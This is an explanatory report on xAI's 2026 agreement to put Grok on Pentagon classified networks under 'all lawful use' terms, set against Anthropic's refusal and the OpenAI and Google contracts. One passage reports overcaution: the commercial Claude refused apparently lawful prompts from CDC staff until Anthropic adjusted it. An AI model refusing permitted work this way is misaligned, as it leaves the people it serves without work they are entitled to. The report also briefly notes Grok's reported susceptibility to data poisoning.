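# The "all lawful use" terms of xAI's agreement to put Grok on the Pentagon's classified networks

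## What is the Grok agreement, and what does "all lawful use" mean?

In February 2026 the artificial intelligence company xAI agreed to let the US military use its language model, Grok, on classified networks for "all lawful use", which means the government may do anything with Grok that the law allows. Anthropic, a competitor, had refused the same terms for its own model, Claude. It wanted a contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. The law may permit some of what Anthropic wanted to rule out, and in those cases the terms xAI reportedly accepted let the government decide whether to use Grok.

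Most of what outsiders know about the agreement comes from Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems*, a February 23, 2026 news report in which a Defense official confirmed that xAI had signed. The contract is not known to be public. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, complained in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the department had given no details of its latest classified AI contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use". Anyone trying to determine the phrase's effect therefore has to rely on ordinary contract practice and the dispute with Anthropic, which is much better documented.

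### The companies, the Pentagon and the networks

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok, a chatbot best known from Musk's social network X. On February 2, 2026, three weeks before news of the Grok agreement, Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, announced that it was buying xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). In July, xAI became SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, because President Trump wanted people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of AI (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

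The customer is the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Documents from 2026 use both names.

Anthropic reached the military's classified systems well before xAI did. US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon also had access to "Claude Gov", a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. These details come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in one of two lawsuits that Anthropic brought after the dispute led to a ban. Until the xAI deal, Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios.

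A classified network is a government network that holds secret information and has no connection to the public internet. The Pentagon grades its computing environments by "impact level", with levels 4 and 5 for unclassified material, some of it sensitive, and levels 6 and 7 for classified material. According to Axios, the most sensitive intelligence work, weapons development and battlefield operations happen on the classified systems. US forces used Claude on these systems during the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir.

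*Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated under oath that a "Grok Gov Model" had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Stanley also listed routine uses, such as writing reports, forecasting supply needs and managing personnel. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Used In US Military Operations Against Iran* (Rana, 2026) placed the work within Project Maven, a Pentagon program that in its early years used AI to analyze drone footage. The statement deserves some caution because the government filed it to protect an xAI data center near Memphis from a pollution lawsuit, which gave Stanley a reason to make Grok sound indispensable. Still, it is a sworn account from the official in charge, and it puts Grok close to the use of force.

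### How a developer's limits reach a customer

A customer who pays for a language model normally gets a license to use it, and the developer keeps the model. The license usually includes a usage policy, which lists what the developer forbids customers to do. A customer who breaks the policy therefore breaks the contract, and the developer can object, suspend the service or end the deal.

Developers also build limits into the product. They train a model to decline certain requests, and they may add filters that detect or block others. When a model declines a request for either reason, it is called a refusal.

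Claude has had all of these. The US District Court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial version: the training, safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and the usage policy. The military's version had weaker protections. Its monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not stop anything. The military's usage policy also allowed more than the commercial one, including analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

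What a model refuses can therefore differ from what the contract prohibits. The model may comply with a use that breaks the policy, or refuse one that nobody objects to. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Nothing in the court's account suggests that the agency had asked for anything unlawful. The limits on a product for the general public were a poor fit for a government health agency. When Anthropic heard about the refusals, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

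### What "all lawful use" changes

"All lawful use" is a contract standard that lets the government use a product for anything the law allows, without also having to comply with the seller's policy as it would under an ordinary license. Officials and reporters also write "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes", apparently with the same meaning.

Suppose a developer's policy forbids customers to pass off the model's writing as a person's. An Army press officer has the model write a retirement greeting to a sergeant, then sends it out under a general's name. No law forbids this, but it breaches the ordinary license, so the developer could complain or even cut off the Army's access. Under "all lawful use", the developer would have no grounds for complaint. If the same officer used the model to forge the general's approval for a payment, that would be fraud, which neither license allows.

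The standard therefore doesn't make any illegal use legal. It matters for uses that the law permits but the seller would have forbidden. Anthropic argued that its two exclusions covered serious cases of this kind. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible, which existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Warren similarly writes that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. If she is right, a contract limited only by law does not prevent the department from using a model in such weapons, though other legal rules would still govern how the military uses them.

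By the time the dispute became public, Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions and was keeping only two. The Pentagon objected as much to a supplier setting limits as to the limits themselves. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) quotes administration officials as saying that the military could not work with a supplier if it had to litigate individual uses, before or after the fact.

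The phrase "all lawful use" does not by itself settle what happens to a model's refusals. A model that declines a lawful request will keep declining it unless someone changes the model or its filters, and a contract may or may not require the developer to do so. Axios reported that xAI, Google and OpenAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. Whether xAI promised anything similar for classified work is not public.

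### From the July 2025 agreements to classified work

The Pentagon and xAI already had a contract when they made the February deal. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes them as two-year agreements to develop prototypes.

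The purpose was to build "agentic AI workflows", in which a model with access to software tools carries out a series of steps on its own instead of answering one question at a time. The Pentagon did not name the missions. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) mentions areas where the department had already expressed interest in AI, including intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection. The CDAO's announcement contains nothing about usage limits.

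xAI was the odd name on the list. AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025) noted that the award came days after xAI had apologized for Grok, which had praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X following an update. Musk and Trump had also been feuding in public. On the day of the award xAI launched "Grok for Government", a line of products that it offered to federal, state, local and national security customers, as described in SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon aims to bolster national security with major investments* (2025).

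By February 2026, Grok, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were all available on the Pentagon's unclassified systems. The wording of the license hardly mattered there. One source told Axios that people would use the models to make PowerPoint slides a bit faster, and that nobody would be developing autonomous weapons. Classified work raised harder questions. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would need "a new or modified agreement" to move into it. xAI also signed a new agreement in February, which suggests that its 2025 award did not cover classified networks either.

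The War Department announced a further agreement on May 1, 2026. Its press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies that will put their technology on level 6 and level 7 networks "for lawful operational use". One of them is SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. It is unclear whether the May agreement replaced the February one, added to it or repeated it. Warren asked Hegseth how the two differ.

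Meanwhile, in August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, its general AI platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). This gave about 3 million military and civilian workers access to Grok, according to *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

### Main events, July 2025 to November 2026

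The dates of the Washington lawsuit come mainly from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and the dates of the talks with Anthropic come mainly from the California court's order.

- July 14, 2025: The Pentagon announces prototype agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- Fall 2025: The Pentagon tells Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude.
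- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.
- February 2: SpaceX announces that it is buying xAI.
- February 23: Axios reports that xAI has signed an agreement for classified use of Grok.
- February 24: Hegseth gives Anthropic until February 27 to accept the standard.
- February 26: Amodei publicly refuses.
- February 27: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
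- February 28: OpenAI describes its own classified deal in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*.
- March 3: Hegseth formally finds Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning that buying from it endangers national security.
- March 9: Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, D.C.
- March 26: The California court provisionally blocks one supply-chain risk designation, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its Washington brief.
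- April 8: The Washington appeals court declines to suspend a parallel designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026).
- May 1: The Pentagon announces classified-network agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX.
- June 15: Stanley states under oath that US forces used Grok in the Iran war.
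- July 6: Warren asks Hegseth for the full text of the contracts.
- August 27: The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- August 31: The Pentagon adds Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil.
- September 25: The Washington appeals court rules 2-1 for the Pentagon, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.
- October 4: Musk says SpaceXAI will become SpaceXSI.
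- October 13: Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case.
- November 20: The request is still pending, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*.

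## What did Axios report, and how much of the contract is public?

There is good evidence that xAI signed the February agreement, but weaker evidence that it accepted "all lawful use." Axios based the second claim in its February 23 report on its own article from four days earlier, in which two unnamed people described talks that were still going on. The contract would settle the question, but the government has not released it.

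### The signing

The New York Times reported the story first, as Axios acknowledged. A Defense official then confirmed it to Axios, which did not give the official's name or post. xAI did not respond to requests for comment, so Axios had no on-the-record source from either side of the contract.

The War Department's May 1 list of suppliers, which includes SpaceX, and Stanley's sworn statement about Grok in the Iran war are strong evidence that xAI signed the agreement.

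Some of the other coverage relies on Axios and so doesn't independently confirm its report. *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs Deal to Bring Grok Into Classified Military Systems* (Abdullahi, 2026) credits Axios for both the signing and the standard. It goes further than Axios in saying that xAI reportedly embraced the Pentagon's terms "without reservation". A company can accept a general standard and still negotiate exceptions to it, and Axios did not report whether xAI had done so. Warren's July letter also cites the Axios article as its source for xAI's February terms.

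### Where the "all lawful use" claim comes from

On February 15, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted a senior administration official who claimed that one of three companies (OpenAI, Google and xAI) had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, but did not say which. The next day, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) reported that an official was confident all three would accept, while a source familiar with the talks said much was still undecided.

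On February 23, Axios appears to have been referring to its February 19 article on the dilemma facing Anthropic's competitors. In that article, a senior administration official said that one of the three companies was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level". A separate source identified the company as xAI, so the official's statement could be true even if that identification was wrong.

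That reading is probably too suspicious. Axios repeated the claim without qualification on February 23, and xAI had by then had several chances to deny it but hadn't. But the February 19 article describes what a company told the Pentagon during negotiations, and a signed contract can differ from that. The talks were also moving quickly. On February 23 a source told Axios that the Pentagon and OpenAI were "not close" to a deal, and OpenAI signed one four days later.

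The officials also had a reason to publicize xAI's consent. They were trying to get OpenAI and Google to accept the same standard, and one person involved acknowledged to Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to set the tone for those negotiations. A competitor that had already agreed would also help. The claim may still be true, but the officials' motive is a reason to see the contract's wording before concluding that xAI kept no limits.

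The phrase "at any classification level" means that the "all lawful use" standard the Pentagon wanted, and xAI reportedly accepted, covers both classified and unclassified work.

The February contract likely contains some version of the phrase. In January, Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, and officials told Axios that they would not compromise on it. But the claim about the February contract is an inference from the Pentagon's bargaining position, and nobody Axios quoted by name confirms it.

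The best on-the-record evidence is the phrase "lawful operational use" in the May 1 press release, which concerns the later agreement. The War Department did not define the phrase there or explain whether "operational" narrows it. OpenAI, which is on the same list of suppliers as SpaceX, says its contract forbids certain uses, including mass domestic surveillance. If OpenAI is right, a contract can contain further restrictions and still fit the department's phrase, so the use of the phrase for SpaceX does not show that xAI has no such restrictions.

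Axios also reported on February 19 that xAI was the only leading AI developer bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, although OpenAI was bidding "in a limited way". OpenAI's part was to translate voice commands into digital instructions, and it excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. xAI was evidently willing to do weapons work that OpenAI avoided. But the contest was separate from the agreement on classified networks, and the bid does not establish that the agreement covers drones or that Grok was good enough to control one.

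### Could Grok replace Claude?

Axios reported on February 23 that it was unclear whether xAI could fully replace Anthropic, or how long that would take, and that Defense officials admitted removing Claude would be very difficult. A week earlier, a senior official had conceded to Axios that the other companies "are just behind" in specialized government applications.

Accounts of Grok's readiness differed over the following weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited a senior Pentagon official as saying that xAI considered Grok ready for classified settings. Abdullahi quotes the New York Times as reporting that people did not consider xAI's model as advanced or reliable as Anthropic's. In a letter to Hegseth dated March 15, Warren (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models didn't have. The report also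 described Grok as more susceptible to "data poisoning", in which manipulated or inaccurate data corrupts the information a model uses.

*A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post in the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, stated that Claude was still the only model deployed on classified networks after both xAI and OpenAI had signed contracts. The war with Iran had already begun by then, so if the post was right, Grok could have joined the war effort only after it started. On March 26, Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) cited insiders who thought ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok might need months to come close to matching Claude for warfare.

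Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters on September 10 that "about 90%" of the military's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected the rest to move by the end of the month. The work that ran through Palantir and the Maven Smart System, a platform the military uses in its operations, had moved months earlier.

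The switch took more than six months from Trump's order of February 27, and Grok was not the only model that replaced Claude. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake and the aim was now to have several. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael speaks for one side of a legal fight over the switch, and his remark about Grok was about its speed, not its accuracy.

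Axios described Grok in February as "available" on the unclassified side, but whatever access Axios meant was narrower than what GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform, now provides. Grok joined that platform only on August 31, more than eight months after officials had said it would follow soon. The version there, which Vincent attributes to "Starshield AI", is cleared for sensitive unclassified data.

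### What the released contract papers contain

Most of what is public about xAI's contract paperwork comes from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request federal records. The news site The Intercept sued the government with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages, which Sam Biddle described in its September 8, 2026, article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. The pages cover the four prototype agreements of July 2025 and later amendments, but the government blacked out large parts of many pages.

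The papers show that all four companies, including xAI, agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", which goes beyond supplying a chatbot. Shared contract language mentions refining the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Anthropic's agreement also mentions autonomous systems, so the term does not by itself mean that a company had agreed to fully autonomous weapons.

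The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on the department's AI strategy, brief it on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and join in tabletop exercises, which are simulations that participants talk through. They also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that having companies report on the dangers of their own products was a conflict of interest.

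These provisions give xAI a way to warn the Pentagon that Grok is unsuited to a task, but The Intercept describes no clause in xAI's papers that lets the company block a use, and none that grants the government "all lawful use". Later versions of the contracts added items for the companies to deliver, but the government blacked out the descriptions of those items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

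The release does not include the most relevant document, the agreement that Axios reported. OpenAI's contract for classified networks, dated February 27, is there, but as of September 8 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to produce the other companies' equivalent contracts.

### Why the missing oversight section proves little

OpenAI's February 27 contract has a section headed "System Oversight". According to The Intercept, none of the released xAI or Google documents has one. This difference alone does not establish that OpenAI kept some supervision over its model and that xAI gave it up.

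The comparison is uneven because it sets OpenAI's classified contract against xAI's papers from the prototype project. The section may well have entered OpenAI's contract only when the company moved to classified networks. If so, OpenAI's 2025 agreement lacked it too, and any counterpart would be in the xAI contract that the government hasn't released.

The public also cannot tell what xAI would be missing, because the government blacked out everything under the heading in OpenAI's section. The text might let OpenAI inspect records of how the military uses its model, or it might equally describe how the military supervises the system, with no role for OpenAI.

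The release is unreliable in at least one place. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a government lawyer first confirmed that a document asking OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" was the signed contract. Hours later the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation, and days later said the document was not the final version. The Intercept had asked only for signed contracts, and nothing in the release was labeled "draft". If the Pentagon released the wrong version of OpenAI's contract, it may have done the same with xAI's.

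Whoever redacted OpenAI's contract left the section's heading visible, so a similar heading in xAI's released papers would probably have been left visible too. None appears, so xAI's prototype agreement probably had no section by that name. It is still unknown whether the classified agreement has one.

### What xAI and the Pentagon have disclosed themselves

xAI advertised its interest in classified work long before February. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI planned custom national security models for classified and other restricted settings. An xAI press release, quoted by The Blaze, promised "government-optimized foundation models to support classified operational workloads". In the passages that these outlets quoted, xAI described products and customers and did not mention limits on use.

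In February, xAI did not respond when Axios asked about the contracts. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In September, xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about its contract.

Congress has had trouble getting the text too. In her March letter, Warren asked Hegseth for a copy of the xAI agreement by March 30, along with any safeguards against leaks of classified information. She also asked whether the department had put Grok through its usual testing. In July, still without the text, she wrote again to ask whether all eight companies on the May list had identical terms, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had not offered Anthropic. If it did, "all lawful use" was more negotiable than officials told Axios.

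### Known and unknown terms

The table separates documents and named officials from what unnamed people told reporters. "Prototype papers" means the released paperwork from xAI's July 2025 agreement.

| Term | Documents and named officials | Unnamed officials and sources | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of an agreement | The War Department listed SpaceX among its classified-network suppliers on May 1, 2026 | A Defense official confirmed xAI's signing to Axios in February | The February text, and whether the May agreement replaced it |
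| Exact wording on use | "For lawful operational use", in the May press release | One company was "ok" with "all lawful use", and a separate source told Axios that it was xAI | The clause itself, in either agreement |
| Networks covered | Impact levels 6 and 7, under the May agreement | "Any classification level" | Whether the February agreement had the same scope |
| Exceptions | The May press release mentions none | Axios reported none | Whether xAI negotiated any |
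| Monitoring | The prototype papers released to The Intercept have no oversight section | Axios reported nothing about xAI | Whether xAI can see how the military uses Grok on classified networks |
| Termination | The Intercept describes no such clause | Axios reported nothing | Who can end the agreement, and on what grounds |
| Price | The CDAO set a $200 million ceiling for the July 2025 prototype agreement | Axios gave no figure for the February agreement | The price of classified use, and whether it counts toward that ceiling |

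## Where did the standard come from, and what did other companies sign?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" Pentagon policy on January 9, 2026, six weeks before news of the Grok agreement. No standard clause carrying out his order appears to be public, so the best evidence of what xAI may have signed is its competitors' contracts. OpenAI published parts of its contract for classified networks, and reporters learned some of the wording of Google's. Both contracts add language about surveillance and autonomous weapons to the general permission. Most of OpenAI's added language still allows any lawful use, though a sentence added in March may be stricter than the law. Google's language is stricter than the law but may not be binding.

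### Hegseth's January memorandum

The order is part of a six-page strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026). Most of the memo is about speed. Hegseth wanted the military to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and made that a main criterion for future purchases. Two sentences on the fifth page deal with suppliers' limits on use, under a heading that ends "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

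That scope includes unclassified work and every kind of AI service, and it seems to include contracts with intermediaries such as Palantir, through which Claude reached the military. Hegseth did not specify whether staff had to rewrite existing contracts by the deadline or only use the language in new ones. The memo instructs the department's staff and does not bind xAI, which owes the Pentagon only what it agreed to in its contract.

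In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a specialist in government procurement law at George Washington University, traces the conflict with Anthropic to this memo. But according to the California court, the Pentagon had told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in the fall of 2025, before the memo. In January, Hegseth made that demand a rule for all suppliers.

### What happened to earlier policy

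Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office to make sure all existing guidance "aligns" with the memo. He did not revoke any earlier AI policy by name, so that office has to work out what must change.

The memo departs most clearly from earlier policy in its use of "responsible AI". The department used to mean checks on a system from design to use in the field, but the memo uses the phrase for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' limits. Defense One (2026) took "any lawful use" to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, rather than a higher one specific to AI.

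Some older documents remained in use. Seven weeks after the memo, OpenAI's contract cited Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's internal policy on autonomy in weapon systems, as a current requirement. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and an older department-wide strategy for data and AI as sources of its authority.

Directive 3000.09 is less secure than it was, because Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements". The directive is department policy, not a statute, so the board can apparently waive it. That does not mean the board has done so or intends to. But Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and a board that took this seriously would be unlikely to protect a slow review.

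### The clauses OpenAI published

OpenAI signed its agreement on February 27, published an excerpt the next day, and announced additional language on March 2. The table breaks down the wording OpenAI released. FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 is a presidential order on intelligence work, and the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the military's role in law enforcement.

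| Subject | What the clause provides | Rules it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the model "for all lawful purposes" | "Applicable law, operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols" |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them | Only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
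| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a person's approval | The same law, regulation and policy |
| Weapons testing | AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems must go through "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" | Directive 3000.09, dated January 25, 2023 |
| Private information in intelligence work | The Pentagon will follow the listed rules when it handles such information | The Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and applicable department directives |
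| Monitoring of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | "As consistent with these authorities" |
| Domestic law enforcement | No use, with exceptions | Whatever the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit |
| Domestic surveillance (March 2) | The Pentagon will not "intentionally" use the model for it | "Consistent with applicable laws", with the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act and FISA as examples |
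| Purchased data (March 2) | No "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data the government buys | The Pentagon's stated understanding of the March 2 limit on domestic surveillance |

The general permission is the standard xAI reportedly accepted, plus some qualifying words that probably don't narrow it much. "Applicable law" repeats "lawful", and "operational requirements" are the military's own needs. "Well-established safety and oversight protocols" could matter, but the published text doesn't identify the protocols or who writes them. The Decoder noted soon after publication that the permission left "plenty of wiggle room".

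### Why "where law requires" adds no limit

Suppose a lease lets a tenant use an apartment for all lawful purposes, then adds that the tenant may not keep a dog where city law forbids it. The added clause doesn't help a landlord who dislikes dogs. If the city forbids dogs, the lease already excluded them, and if the city allows dogs, the clause doesn't apply.

OpenAI's weapons clause has the same structure. It bars the model from independently directing an autonomous weapon only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Otherwise, the Pentagon can rely on the general permission. If Senator Warren is right that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, the clause's reference to "law" adds little protection, and any protection has to come from regulation or department policy.

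Because OpenAI's clause refers to policy, the Pentagon would break the contract if it departed from its own policy, even without breaking the law. A supplier with a bare "all lawful use" contract would have no grounds to object to the same departure. But the Pentagon writes its own policy, so this protection is only useful if the Pentagon can't escape the clause by rewriting the policy.

Most of the original surveillance language follows the same pattern. The Pentagon must already comply with the Fourth Amendment and FISA, so a promise to do so adds no new limit. The ban on "unconstrained monitoring" arguably still allows a monitoring program that needs a senior official's approval, since that approval is a constraint.

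Clauses like these also fit Hegseth's order. He wanted no limits on lawful military applications, and these clauses forbid only unlawful ones. This may be part of why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's wording days after threatening Anthropic over its own. Tillipman makes the related point that Anthropic wanted prohibitions it could enforce itself, while OpenAI's contract refers to rules that the Pentagon interprets.

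OpenAI disagrees that the language is empty. It says the department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract explicitly excludes it from "lawful use." On that reading, the clauses record how both sides understand the law, so in a dispute OpenAI could point to an interpretation the Pentagon had signed. Tillipman answers that such an agreement lasts only until the government's interpretation changes, and that the company would have to seek a remedy months or years after the contested use.

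OpenAI's descriptions of the contract are stronger than the clauses it published. One of its stated red lines is that nobody will use its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems. In September a spokesperson, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects this restriction. But the published clause covers only weapons that the model directs "independently", and only where some rule requires human control. An unpublished part of the contract may contain a flat ban. If it doesn't, the red line depends mostly on OpenAI's technical safeguards rather than on the published clause. The Intercept concluded that the drafting allows any use the government considers legal.

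### Would the contract hold if the law changed?

OpenAI says in its published FAQ that its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today". The company says the military's use must therefore still meet today's standards if the government changes the law or its policies.

A contract can hold the Pentagon to rules as they stood on a given date. For example, it could incorporate the January 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon would then owe OpenAI compliance with that text even after replacing the directive. This matters when the rules become looser. If Congress made them stricter, the new law would bind the Pentagon whatever the contract said.

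The published clauses offer little support for OpenAI's reading. The phrase "as they exist today" comes from OpenAI's explanation and does not appear in the contract language OpenAI quoted. Directive 3000.09 is the only rule in that language with a date that identifies a version, and it appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" with no date. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the names of those laws, which Congress has amended many times. "Applicable law" most naturally means the law that applies when the military uses the model.

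*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) addressed this question two days after OpenAI published the clauses. It quotes the contract with emphasis on "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law", a phrase that does not tie the law to a date. The unpublished text could still contain a proper freeze. Tillipman also leaves that possibility open, but notes that without the full agreement the public cannot assess how a freeze would work or how OpenAI would enforce it. Even a well-written freeze might not last, because the government has unusual powers as a customer, such as ending a contract for its own convenience.

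### What the March 2 amendment added

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later acknowledged that the company had "rushed" the deal. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. Tillipman attributes the March 2 amendment to this backlash, not to a formal legal review.

Tillipman identified two weak points in the amendment. One is the word "intentionally". Suppose an intelligence analyst has the model map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, and the result includes a list of Americans who phoned the dealer. The analyst didn't set out to monitor Americans, so the Pentagon could argue that the clause doesn't apply, even though it now has information about them. Tillipman warns that the word "may swallow the prohibition" unless the contract defines domestic surveillance or regulates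 incidental results like this list.

The other weak point is the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws". It could mean that the Pentagon accepts the ban and will also obey the law, or that the ban covers only what the law prohibits. Under the second reading, the amendment has the same problem as the original clauses. Tillipman leans toward that reading because the rest of the contract leaves interpretation to the government.

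The sentence about purchased data is evidence for the first reading. Commercially available information is data about people, such as phone locations, that anyone can buy, and the government can often buy it legally. If the amendment banned only illegal surveillance, it would be strange to add that the ban includes data the government buys. Courts generally try to avoid readings that make a clause pointless, so OpenAI has a decent argument that this sentence forbids something the law permits, although the word "deliberate" leaves open the case of the arms dealer's contacts.

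OpenAI also said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this assurance, so it is unclear whether the contract contains it.

This shows that the Pentagon would negotiate, but it doesn't establish what xAI signed. OpenAI told The Intercept that it rejected the department's proposed language calling for models with "minimal refusal rates", and that the department agreed to remove it. OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. xAI could have asked for similar clauses, but it may not have wanted any. Altman seems to have expected that it wouldn't. According to Tillipman, he told employees that some competitor, presumably xAI, would effectively tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". That was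 a rival's guess, made in a meeting where he was defending his own deal, so it is weak evidence.

### Google's deal

Google made an agreement for classified work about two months after OpenAI. The news site The Information reported it on April 28, citing one person familiar with the matter, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source confirmed to Axios that the deal allowed "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Google has confirmed that the contract exists but has not published it, so the evidence for its wording is weaker than for OpenAI's.

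Google's deal reportedly permits use for "any lawful government purpose". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes another clause from The Information's report, in which the two sides agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

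Unlike OpenAI's weapons clause, this one doesn't depend on what the law requires, so it could restrict lawful uses if it is binding. The wording makes that doubtful, because contracts usually impose duties with "shall" or "will", and "should not" reads more like advice. The clause also doesn't identify who decides what oversight is "appropriate". It is unclear whether the oversight wording applies to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, the clause would allow mass surveillance of Americans as long as people supervised it.

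Another provision weakens the clause further. Google does not have "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. If the Pentagon lawfully used Gemini in a way the parties had agreed it "should not" be used, Google could presumably complain but not stop the operation. Google also reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own.

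More than 560 Google employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse such an arrangement. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote afterward that Google was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". That is a fair description of the clause as reported, though Google might argue that stating what a product is "not intended for" can still matter in a dispute over who is responsible for harm.

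### The May agreements and xAI

The Pentagon's May 1 press release announcing eight agreements contains no clauses from them, only the phrase "lawful operational use". SpaceX's inclusion suggests that there may be a newer agreement covering Grok, but the release doesn't mention xAI's February deal, and nothing public establishes that the May agreement replaced it.

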